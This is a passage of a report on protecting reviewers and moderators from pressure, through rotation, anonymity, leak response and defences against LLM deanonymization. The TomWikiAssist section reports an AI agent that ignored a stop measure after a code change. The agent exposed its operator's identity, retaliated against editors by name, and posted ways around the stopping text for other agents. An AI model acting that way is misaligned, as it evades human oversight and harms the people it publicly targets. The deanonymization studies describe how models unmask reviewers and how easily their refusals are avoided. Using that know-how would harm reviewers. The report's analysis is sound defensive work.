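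Measures against bribery can make threats worse. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) describes a study of Italian towns by Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín. Mayors and other executives earn 28.6% more in towns above 5,000 residents. Between 2014 and 2020, those in towns just above that threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack than those in towns just below it. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín argue that better-paid officials were less willing to serve criminal interests, so criminals turned to violence. Rotation, like higher pay, makes officials harder to bribe.

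In a nationwide survey of customs inspectors in Madagascar, close to a third reported regular threats from businesses. The survey didn't compare inspectors by how they were given cases, so it doesn't show whether random assignment reduced the threats. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* reports that the managers who introduced the reforms also faced personal threats, from firms that had lost their privileges. Whoever runs a project's review rota could become a target in the same way.

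The bribery experiments are therefore good evidence that rotation weakens a continuing relationship between a reviewer and a contributor, but poor evidence about a single attack by a stranger, such as the one on Shambaugh. If attacks continue, the rota may also lose members. *Plata o Plomo?* (2006), another model by the same three economists, predicts that the threat of punishment discourages able people from taking public office. Volunteer reviewers have even less reason to stay than public officials do.

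### Public rotas and missing context

An attacker can see who is on duty from a public rota. Keeping the rota private helps only partly, because platforms also reveal assignments. Since the changes described in GitHub's *New code review assignment settings and team filtering improvements* (2021), a pull request's page has shown when GitHub assigned a reviewer automatically. Under round robin, someone who follows these pages can often work out whose turn is next.

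A random draw prevents an attacker from choosing a target in advance, but the assignment still reveals who the reviewer is. To keep the reviewer anonymous, the project has to make the draw in a private channel and answer from a project account. It should also keep absences private, because outsiders can rule out anyone they know is away. Rust's bot, for example, can read a list of reviewers on holiday from a settings file, which would expose those absences if the file is public.

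Newcomers on a rota may not know the code or the history behind a decision. In a simulation, Hajari and colleagues replaced one reviewer on each past pull request. When they chose replacements who would learn the most from the review, reviewers' knowledge of the affected files fell by 41% on average. When they chose experts with little current work, that knowledge rose by 7.4%. But those experts were often weakly committed to the project, and the number of files understood by few or no active developers rose by 46%.

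The researchers' preferred method assigns most reviews to experts with little current work, and turns to committed learners when too few people know a file. In simulation, this raised knowledge during reviews by 3% and cut the number of poorly understood files by 28%. In Rust, it reduced the share of reviews done by the busiest fifth of reviewers from 84% to 68%. In the example with ten reviewers, that would lower the two busiest reviewers' yearly risk from 34% to 29%. Preserving expertise therefore limits how evenly a project can share the exposure. The simulation measured familiarity with files, which doesn't guarantee better decisions.

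US rules force the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to another after a fixed term. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied audits from 2008 to 2014 and found little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit teams worked more hours after a change of partner, and handovers appeared more disruptive when several members of the team were new at once. To ease the transition, firms had the next partner "shadow" the current one.

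A project can copy this by letting a new reviewer follow a colleague's cases before taking a turn, and by replacing one reviewer at a time. A short handover note should list open submissions, promises made to contributors, and any threats. Threats are easy to forget, but a reviewer who doesn't know about them may answer a hostile account unprepared.

### Inconsistent decisions and repeated submissions

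Different reviewers apply the same rule differently. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 27% more violations than returning ones. Even after adjustment for differences in strictness, a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because people pay more attention the first time. Restaurants also adapted to what their own inspector cared about, which is harder to do under rotation.

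If reviewers judge submissions inconsistently, a contributor whose submission is refused could cite that as bias. To reduce inconsistency, reviewers can separately judge the same ten old submissions once or twice a year, then discuss where they disagreed. If they often disagree about a rule, they should rewrite the rule.

Inconsistency between reviewers also lets an agent get a bad submission accepted by resubmitting it. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting a bad submission, and the project assigns a new reviewer every time. An agent that submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting it accepted, and ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. The agent can resubmit with almost no effort, while every attempt takes up a reviewer's time.

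It is unclear whether agents already resubmit work to find lenient reviewers. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 142 of 600 rejected pull requests by agents duplicated an existing one, but several agents may have been working on the same problem. The customs brokers in Madagascar are better evidence that people will seek out a lenient gatekeeper, though they did so through bribery, not resubmission.

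The best protection is a record of earlier refusals that every reviewer can search. Many projects have no such record. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the pull requests, more than for any single reason on their list. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) likewise found that maintainers often reject agents' security fixes without recording why. An entry can be short, as in this invented example:

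> We refused this change on 3 December 2026 under rule 2, which requires a person to submit each change. The account's profile describes it as an autonomous agent. The change rewrites date parsing in two files and matches one we refused on 12 November from another account. We should reconsider this one if a person submits it and can answer questions about it.

The entry describes the change as well as the account, because an agent can return under another name, as the agent in the July incident considered doing. It leaves out the reviewer's name in case somebody leaks the record. The project should also store the entries outside the pull requests, because pull requests can disappear. Seven of those that Raskin and colleagues collected were gone from GitHub before they could finish studying them.

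The message that closes a pull request shouldn't encourage people to resubmit the same work in the hope of a different result. A bot used by Electron, a tool for building desktop programs, invites contributors to resubmit if they believe it closed their pull request by mistake. It would be safer for the message to state what has to change before they resubmit.

The project should assign each resubmission to a new reviewer. Returning it to the person who refused it would also prevent contributors from looking for a lenient reviewer, but it would restore the repeated contact that rotation prevents. The new reviewer should read the record and consider only what has changed. If nothing has, the reviewer can close the request by pointing to the earlier reasons. A contributor who thinks those reasons were wrong can appeal once, to someone who reviews the whole case again.

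## Anonymous reviewers and pseudonymous moderators

Rotation spreads attacks among reviewers, but an attacker who learns who handled a submission can still go after that person. Hiding reviewers' identities prevents this for as long as they stay hidden. This protection depends on how many people could have made the decision and how much a single mistake reveals to an outsider.

### Four ways to hide a reviewer

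A project has to decide whether to publish its list of reviewers and what name or label to put on each decision.

Scientific journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors, and often don't publish a list of possible reviewers. The anonymity set then includes everyone the editor might plausibly have asked, which can be hundreds of people in a broad field and a handful in a narrow one. The Oversight Board publishes its members' names but keeps their assignments secret. This lets outsiders check the members' qualifications, but it limits the anonymity set to the people on the list.

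Wikipedia's editors mostly use lasting pseudonyms, so anyone can look up what an account has done. Journals more often use a new label for each case, such as "Reviewer 2". Authors can reply to that reviewer, but the label doesn't connect the reviewer to any other paper.

| Form | Anonymity set | What one slip exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers unknown to authors, no published pool | Everyone the editors might plausibly have asked | One person's part in one decision, and their place in the pool |
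| Published pool, secret assignments | Everyone on the list whom outsiders can't rule out | One person's part in one decision |
| Lasting pseudonym | Everyone who might be behind the account | Every decision under that name, past and future |
| Fresh label for each case | Everyone in the pool who could have taken the case | One decision |

The choice of label matters more as decisions accumulate. Suppose a moderator makes 500 decisions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip that reveals who they are, such as posting a comment from the wrong account. The chance of at least one slip is 39%, whether the moderator keeps one pseudonym or uses a fresh label for each decision. Under a lasting pseudonym, one slip exposes all 500 decisions, so the expected number exposed is about 197. With fresh labels, each slip exposes only one decision, so the expected number is 0.5.

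Small clues can also identify someone when combined. An account's working hours, specialist knowledge and absences may each fit only a tenth of the people who could be behind it. If the clues are unrelated, four of them narrow 10,000 candidates to about one. Using a new label for each decision gives outsiders fewer clues to combine, because the labels don't show which decisions came from the same person. Writing style can still link them. *ECHO* (2026), a study of anonymous peer review, points out that a text may carry signs of its author's identity even without a name.

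Lasting pseudonyms have advantages too. A community can judge editors by their record before trusting them with more power, and a contributor can show that the same account has treated them unfairly several times. With fresh labels, only the organisers can see such a pattern, so they have to look for it.

A project can hide its reviewers' names and still publish their reasons. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes anonymous reviews of all its submissions, including rejected ones. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI to compare ICLR's 2023 reviews with the 2022 reviews from NeurIPS, another large conference. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. The conferences differ in other ways, so publication may not be the reason, but the comparison gives no sign that publishing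 reviews made them worse.

### The TomWikiAssist case

Wikipedia's dispute with the agent TomWikiAssist shows what one agent did when people using pseudonyms stopped it. The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, published on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. The agent began editing in the first week of March 2026, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised its writing as AI-generated. The agent soon admitted it was an AI and added a disclosure to its user page.

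The agent's first blog post about the matter, *Being Flagged* (2026), was mild. The agent called the warning it had received "a reasonable response to a genuine pattern" and conceded that it should have disclosed from the start that it was an AI.

An editor then posted text designed to trigger the safety features of Claude, the Anthropic model behind the agent, and the agent stopped posting. An administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, and has since spoken to the press.

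Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, a public page for messages to and from that user. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what its purpose was. The agent replied at length a day later and gave its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for, according to The Wikipedian. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's identity, but the people who wrote its rules did not anticipate an agent that exposes its own operator.

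When an editor posted the stopping text a second time, it had no effect. The editor searched the agent's public code history and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

The matplotlib agent had only planned an appeal, but this agent posted a formal complaint on its talk page, under a heading that included "Conduct concerns". It cited three Wikipedia policies and alleged incivility, because the editor had called it a "clanker" (a derogatory word for a robot), and harassment, because of the stopping text. It also called requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle such cases, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

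The agent moved the dispute to its blog. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the block but criticised two editors by account name. It wrote that one of them had asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed to ask whether the operator was reading. It claimed that the stopping text didn't affect its responses, although the first attempt had apparently worked. The post didn't mention the agent's own complaint.

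According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent waited 48 hours before publishing its criticism, following its own rule for calming down. It also posted on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where it described the text meant to stop it and suggested ways around it. That post could cause more trouble for other gatekeepers than the criticism did, because it may help other agents get past the same measure.

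The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial-modelling software company Covexent. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, followed its first few edits, and then let it act alone without checking closely. He found some of its articles strange. He did not object much to the block, but thought the editors went too far when they tried to manipulate the agent and find out who he was. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as "surprised how upset some people got".

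Gizmodo noted his admission that he might have prompted the posts. That admission and the apparent change to the code make the agent look less independent than its posts suggest. An editor dealing with such an agent should assume its operator may be reading and may step in.

### Comparing the two attacks

The attack on Shambaugh used his full name and his record as a maintainer. TomWikiAssist's posts criticised editors by account name and dealt mostly with what they had done in that dispute. An employer searching for an editor's legal name would not find the posts if that name appeared nowhere beside the pseudonym. But at least one of the editors has since spoken to reporters under a legal name as well, so an employer can now make the connection by searching.

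These two cases can't show that pseudonyms made the difference. The matplotlib agent had an instruction in its personality file not to stand down, while TomWikiAssist had a rule about calming down before posting. Their operators also gave them different jobs, and at least one operator may have prompted the posts.

Pseudonyms would not have prevented a harsher attack either, because an account's record stays public. For example, Chaotic Enby also proposed the encyclopedia's stricter AI guideline, as Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*. An agent looking for signs of prejudice could use that against the person who blocked it. TomWikiAssist's two posts did not mention the editors' past work, so the milder tone was probably due more to the agent than to the pseudonyms.

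Other agents may not retaliate at all. On 19 March, Wikipedia's administrators discussed a second suspected agent that had ignored warnings but stopped when they blocked it. For now, the effect of pseudonyms on agents is a guess. Matias expects harassment by agents, both unintended and directed, to become more common, so better comparisons may become possible.

### The ICLR leak

Better evidence about hidden identities comes from ICLR, a conference whose reviewers suddenly lost their anonymity. ICLR runs its reviewing through OpenReview, a platform that many AI conferences use. Authors and reviewers normally don't learn each other's names. Area chairs, also anonymous to authors, weigh the reviews and write a summary judgement on each paper.

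On 27 November 2025, at 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time, ICLR's organisers learned of an OpenReview bug that revealed the names of all three groups. According to an OpenReview statement quoted by the software company Atoms, the bug was in a profile search in OpenReview's API, the interface through which other programs request data. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour.

By then, people had copied the data. According to ICLR's first full account, a dataset covering more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference, was circulating by midday. Early the next morning, the organisers found that somebody had posted public comments on 600 papers, identifying their reviewers.

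The organisers also heard that people might have used the bug since 11 November. A later ICLR retrospective dates the bug to the start of the discussion period, when authors and reviewers exchange arguments, about three weeks before the mass copying. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) lists ACL, KDD and ICML among the other conferences affected.

Reports of pressure on reviewers followed immediately. Some described possible collusion between authors and reviewers. The organisers also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. Reviewers felt pressured to change their scores, in many cases by people outside the ICLR community.

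The organisers froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state, and assigned each paper a new area chair so that anyone with the leaked list would no longer know whom to influence. They had considered starting again with new reviewers, but that would have created too much work and disrupted other conferences.

The new area chairs read the original reviews and discussion, and tried to infer what would have happened if the discussion had continued normally. ICLR put them in groups of three so they could consult each other on difficult papers. It also let them ask for less work and extended their deadline to 6 January. OpenReview and ICLR banned the person who had spread the names, and ICLR rejected papers by community members who had tried to collude or harassed others.

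Restoring the old scores removed the effects of pressure, but it also removed changes that reviewers had made for good reasons. ICLR eventually decided on 13,763 papers and found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, which it took as a sign that its approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show whether individual papers got the right decision.

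The leak resembles an experiment because the papers and reviewers stayed the same while the reviewers' names became known. Before the leak, anyone who wanted to threaten or bribe a reviewer first had to find out who the reviewer was. Once the names were out, some people threatened or bribed reviewers. *ECHO* cites the incident as evidence that reviewers' anonymity is more than a convention and protects the integrity of peer review, which seems right.

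It is much less clear how much pressure anonymity had prevented. ICLR did not publish the number of threats or bribes, or a comparable figure from earlier years. It asked people to report misconduct, so it probably heard about incidents that would normally go unreported. The publicity may also have attracted troublemakers who had never cared about peer review.

ICLR describes pressure from people, and neither of its accounts mentions harassment by AI agents, so the incident doesn't show what an agent would do with a reviewer's name. But an agent, like a person, needs to know whom to contact, and it can write to thousands of reviewers with little effort. A similar leak could do more harm if someone gave the leaked names to a group of agents.

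Other organisers threatened to punish anyone who used the leaked names. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS promised the maximum penalties for retaliation, including removal from the conference and referral to a researcher's institution. The ACL, the main association for research on computers and language, warned of rejected papers and bans lasting several years. These penalties can deter researchers who need to publish, but they do little to deter an outsider or an anonymous operator.

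ICML also doubled its donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff, more thorough security audits and rewards for people who report flaws, according to *To Our Reviewers* (2025). Prevention is a better defence against attackers who have nothing to lose, because it doesn't depend on catching them.

### Keeping identity records safe

Somebody in a project has to know who its anonymous reviewers are, because otherwise the project can't detect fake identities or investigate complaints. OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer and senior reviewer profiles with fake identities while investigating several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025.

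In a small project, one record keeper and a deputy should hold the list that connects labels to people. Neither should be the project's public contact, who shouldn't know who decided a case. A project that uses an outside platform should also ask which of the platform's staff can see the list.

The record keepers should store the list outside the submission system, which needs only the labels. The Eclipse Foundation's *Security Incident Review* shows the benefit of separate storage. In 2025, one of the foundation's websites revealed some users' locations and chat names because a standard software module was running without the recommended restrictions. The foundation, which hosts open-source projects, also collects full postal addresses from people who can change its code, but the fault did not expose those addresses because they were stored outside the affected system.

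Record keepers should look up one case at a time and write down the reason for each search. The system should have no command that exports the whole list of names, and it should alert both keepers if someone requests many names in a short time. These limits would not stop every leak, but they could keep a fault from exposing thousands of reviewers at once.

Deleting old links between reviewers and cases further limits the damage from a leak. A project that makes 500 decisions a year would expose 2,500 of them in a leak if it kept the links for five years, but about 123 if it deleted each link after 90 days. It should keep a link longer if an appeal, complaint or lawsuit is still open.

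Programming interfaces (APIs) need particular attention because a page can look anonymous in a web browser while the same system sends names to any program that requests them. OpenReview's fault had existed for about three weeks before the organisers heard of it, and the Eclipse Foundation's for about nine weeks. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in HotCRP, another review platform. An attacker used the flaw to download about 500 papers, but it did not reveal the names of authors or reviewers. The faulty code was three months old. After every upgrade, someone should log in as an ordinary contributor and check what the system returns.

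Reviewers' own AI tools could also expose their identities. The agent TomWikiAssist disclosed its operator's name unprompted, and an agent that helps a pseudonymous moderator could do the same. Moderators should keep their legal names out of the files and accounts that such a tool can read. A project that uses AI to sort submissions should deny the tool access to the identity list, since a submission may contain hidden instructions to reveal it.

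### The first hours after a leak

The project should first stop the leak, taking the system offline if necessary, and save the logs, which may show whose names were copied. It should then freeze reviews, decisions and public comments at the same time. ICLR froze its review forms about six hours after the first warning, but it left public comments open until the next morning, when it found reviewers' names in them.

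Affected reviewers should hear from the project before the public does. ICLR posted its first public statement about three hours after the warning. The first email to reviewers in its timeline went out 21 hours after that, and by then the names were already under the 600 papers. An email about support for reviewers followed three days later. A small project can write to its reviewers within the hour, even if it doesn't yet know everything. An invented example:

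> Outsiders could see your name and the submissions you reviewed from 1 September until 9:40 this morning. We have found no sign that they could see your email or home address. We have fixed the fault and frozen all open decisions, and other reviewers will take over yours. Please don't answer anyone who contacts you about a review. Forward the message to our safety address instead, and a colleague will call you today if you want help. If anyone threatens you physically, call the police first.

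The public notice can be just as short. Kohler published one on the day of the HotCRP attack, explaining what the attacker had taken and what the attacker could not see, confirming that the flaw was fixed, and saying where to send questions. A project that handles personal data in the EU may also have to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

The project should ask websites to remove copies of the leaked names. ICLR got every public copy it knew of taken down within four days. But nobody can retrieve private copies, so the project should assume an attacker will always have the names. It should give open cases to people whose names were not leaked, and let exposed reviewers take a break without explaining why. A moderator whose long-term pseudonym has been exposed can start again under a new one, but this protects only future decisions.

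Finally, the project should check every decision made while the fault was open, since someone may have exploited it before anyone reported it. ICLR could undo possible interference because it still had the reviews from before the discussion began. A project that overwrites old versions would have to ask its reviewers to recall their original opinions.

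## How AI models identify anonymous reviewers, and what still hides them

The text of a review can reveal who wrote it, even if nobody leaks the reviewers' names. Identifying the author of an anonymous text used to take skill and, usually, samples of each suspect's writing. Several studies from 2026 show that AI models can now often do it cheaply, sometimes from a single text. An AI agent could therefore try to find out which anonymous reviewer turned it down. We don't know how often agents would try, because neither of the two detailed cases of agents pressuring maintainers involved an anonymous reviewer.

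### What a single review reveals

The strongest evidence comes from a test of five models in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. ICML never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models can't have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the work alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

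Each model read one review at a time and had to name the writer without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, the company's older Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested that anyone can download and run, was right for 5%. The scoring allowed for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Stricter scoring lowered Fable 5.2's result to 50%.

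The models used more than the topic to identify reviewers. In a separate test on signed journal reviews, Opus 5.5 named the correct reviewer 28% of the time when it read the review, but 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. For one of the signed reviews, Fable 5.2 explained its correct answer by pointing to British spelling, a specialist argument about economic growth, and how the reviewer described their own field.

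A public list of reviewers makes them much easier to identify. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's website and told it to choose among them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its success rate rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. When the writer was on the list, the model picked the right name about nine times in ten. A software project's list of maintainers is usually far shorter than ICML's list.

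Safeguards in the models rarely prevent this. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of texts when the researchers' software connected to them directly. When the researchers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the direct connection. Developers could evidently make refusals more common, but for now an operator can avoid most of them by connecting to the model directly.

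### Clues in the reviewer's other work

Many conferences ask people who submit papers to review other submissions. *ECHO* tested whether an outsider could connect an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission. It used 298 reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names, so the researchers could remove the names and still check the answers.

For each review, a program compared the terminology and writing style with those of submissions from the same field (a median of 414). It also used the replies that those submissions' authors had written to their own reviewers. A language model then examined the 20 best matches. The reviewer's own submission came first for 35% of reviews and was in the top ten for 63%, compared with 5% by chance. The whole test cost $2.74, or about a cent per review. With OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra, the reviewer's own submission came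 first for 56%.

A match identifies a paper, which may have several authors, so it narrows the reviewer down to a short list. Matching could be less accurate at a real conference, because every reviewer in the test had a submission among the candidates, and a large conference has thousands of submissions instead of a few hundred. But the rate can also be higher than 63%. When Astra examined every candidate for 20 of the reviews, it placed the right one in the top ten 19 times, for about $11 per review.

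Models can identify reviewers by their interests as well as by their writing style. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 researchers on the same task. Random guessing would have produced 20%, so the human result is oddly low and the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. The study is about authors, but reviewers also reveal what they know and care about.

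The same study suggests that an anonymity set hides a reviewer better when it contains a few colleagues with the same speciality than when it contains many people who could never have written the review. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. When the wrong candidates did closely related work, the shortlist grew to 2.8 names and included the author only 52% of the time.

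Lasting pseudonyms give an outsider more text to work with. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each profile's owner had linked to their LinkedIn page. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each profile and access to web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its identifications were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

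These people were easier to identify than most, because they had never tried to hide and may have written more freely about themselves. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, from which Anthropic had removed some personal details. It appeared to identify nine of the scientists and misidentify two others, but the researchers had no answer key and judged the matches themselves.

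The risk grows as an account reveals more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is another reason to give reviewers a new label for each case.

### Who is exposed

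Reviewers are most at risk of being identified when a model has learned about them from their public writing. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0.

The number of papers or citations a reviewer had was only weakly related to how often Fable 5.2 identified them. A stronger predictor was how often their name appeared near the names of machine-learning conferences in a large collection of web text. A little-cited researcher who often appears online may therefore be easier to identify than a highly cited one who doesn't.

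Reddit comments give more direct evidence of how public writing affects identification. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31% of 1,258 recent comments, and the rate depended heavily on how active the account had been in the same forum over an earlier 12-month period.

| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Comments whose account Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
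| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

In these results, models identified accounts, and finding the legal identity behind an account is a separate step. It is easy if the person uses the same username on a site that shows their real name, and can be very hard if they use it nowhere else. Programmers have particular reason to be careful, because Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology.

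Newcomers and people who write little in public are much safer, but this may not last. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, its success rate rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it rose from zero to 8%. Newer models can also identify more people. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models.

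Reviewers can roughly gauge their exposure by asking several models to rate their familiarity with the reviewer's name and usernames. A high rating is a clear warning, but a low one is weaker reassurance, because more than half of the Reddit comments that Gemini 4 Argon attributed correctly came from accounts it had rated as largely unfamiliar. A project should repeat the check when major new models come out.

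It can also ask someone with little public writing to draft the refusals that need original text. Rotating this task among all the reviewers, including well-known ones, would make some refusals much easier to trace than others.

None of these studies tested models on pull request refusals. Desai and colleagues used only Reddit comments of at least 200 words, and many refusals are much shorter. Their results are therefore a better guide to the risk for a journal reviewer than for a maintainer who closes a request with two sentences.

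### How well the defences work

Researchers have tested only some defences by changing one thing and trying to identify the same writers again. The table lists those tests first, in order of their largest effect, then comparisons between different texts, and finally a defence that nobody has measured. The top-ten figures come from *ECHO* and the others from Desai and colleagues.

| Defence | Measured effect | Main weakness |
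|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the review with AI | Correct names fell from about 41% to 15%; the reviewer's submission was in the top ten for 50% of reviews instead of 63% | The content still contains clues |
| Not publishing the list of reviewers | Correct names fell from 76% to 55% | Outsiders may be able to reconstruct the list |
| Not publishing authors' replies to reviewers | The reviewer's submission was in the top ten for 55% of reviews instead of 63% | Readers lose the replies |
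| Leaving out citations of the reviewer's own work | 80% correct with such citations, 17% without | Few reviews have them, and the reviews differed in other ways |
| Giving shorter reasons | 68% correct for full reviews, 31% for shorter summaries | Only two people wrote the summaries |
| Delaying the release of reviews | Not measured | Protects reviewers only until release |

The first result on rewriting came from a test on 398 past reviews, contributed by the six researchers who wrote them. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each review to hide the writer's style while keeping the meaning, and then Opus 5.5 and Argon tried to name the writers. The test did not include Fable 5.2, which was better at naming the writers of the original reviews. Rewriting also helped less with other texts. For example, Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit text fell only from 17% to 10%.

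*ECHO* helps explain why rewriting doesn't hide reviewers better. Heavy rewriting cut the information in the style clues from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information in the content clues barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. Each bit doubles the estimated probability of the right submission. After a light edit for grammar and clarity, the right submission was in the top ten for 57% of reviews. The researchers did not adjust their program to rewritten text, so a determined attacker might do better.

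Rewriting may hide an author better when the instructions name specific habits to change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that guesses who wrote a news article and then lists the features that gave the author away. When the articles were unaltered, the true author was among the agent's top three guesses for 15.6% of them. An ordinary paraphrase reduced this to 3.5%, and a rewrite that targeted the listed features reduced it to 1.2%. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a much older model, and the targeted rewrite had the advantage of being based on what this particular attacker looked for. A reviewer can still ask a rewriting tool to change specific habits, such as a favourite phrase or unusually long sentences.

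The company that runs a rewriting tool may see both the original text and the reviewer's account, so a project should run the tool on its own computers or provide a shared account. The reviewer has to check that the new version still makes the same points. A project that forbids AI-generated text should also expect to be accused of hypocrisy if it sends AI-rewritten refusals. It can avoid this by using standard closing text where possible and disclosing the rewriting otherwise.

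Keeping the list of reviewers unpublished had almost as large an effect, but mainly journals and conferences can do this, because a software project's public merges reveal its maintainers anyway.

Reviewers lose little by leaving out self-citations, but doing so would reduce the overall risk only slightly. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews that Desai and colleagues tested cited the reviewer's own work. If removing those citations had cut the identification rate for these reviews from 80% to 17%, the rate for all the reviews would have fallen by about four percentage points. The real benefit might be even smaller, because reviewers who cite themselves may also be better known, and so easier to identify anyway. A maintainer's equivalent of a self-citation is a link to their own issue or earlier change.

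The evidence on length is weaker. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. It also did worse on meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews of a paper and recommend a decision. But the meta-reviews came from only two writers, and each had a single author, so the result doesn't prove that texts written by a group are safe.

Nobody has tested whether filling in a form hides reviewers better than free text. A form should at least discourage personal remarks, as in this invented refusal:

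> As I found when I rewrote this parser in 2019 (see my talk), caching here is a fool's errand. The offsets drift after a clock change, as I keep having to point out.

On a form, the same reviewer could write:

The change breaks rule 3 (correctness) because it gives the wrong time for dates after a clock change. Running the date tests with the time zone set to London would check this.

The form removes the reviewer's history and phrasing and gives the contributor more useful feedback, but it still shows what the reviewer knows.

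Delaying publication protects decisions that are still open. The method in *ECHO* needs both the reviews and the submissions, so an outsider can't use it during the review process if the organisers keep either private until the end. This makes it harder to identify reviewers in time to threaten or bribe them into changing a decision. Once both are public, however, someone who wants revenge can use the method.

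Platforms can also limit bulk downloads of users' comments, which Lermen and colleagues suggest might reduce large-scale attacks. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block deanonymization, because an attacker can split it into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising and searching.

### When a model names the wrong person

An attacker can also do harm by identifying the wrong person. Suppose an agent uses Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote each of 1,000 anonymous refusals, and accuses someone only when the model's stated confidence is at least 25%. In tests by Desai and colleagues on public texts, a quarter of the model's answers met this threshold, and 87% of those were right. At these rates, the agent would make 250 accusations, about 32 of them against the wrong person.

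The 87% comes from a mixture of stories, papers, Reddit comments and journal reviews, so the rate for refusals could be quite different. The number of false accusations also depends on how careful the attacker is. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But an agent that acted on every answer would usually be wrong even with Fable 5.2, because only 27% of its answers on these texts were correct.

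False accusations also become a larger share of the total when most reviewers are hard to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of targets the attacker could possibly match to a known person. Let *r* and *w* be the chances that the attacker names the right or the wrong person for such a target, and *f* the chance that the attacker names somebody for a target who can't be matched. Then:

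precision = π*r* / (π*r* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*)

With invented values of 60% for *r*, 5% for *w* and 10% for *f*, 92% of the accusations would be correct if the attacker could match every target, but only 39% if it could match one in ten. Hiding most reviewers well therefore reduces the number of correct accusations, but a larger share of the accusations fall on bystanders. A cautious attacker can avoid many of these mistakes by staying silent more often. In one of the researchers' tests on Reddit profiles, the attack could keep 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 had a match, although it then found only about 9% of the targets that had one.

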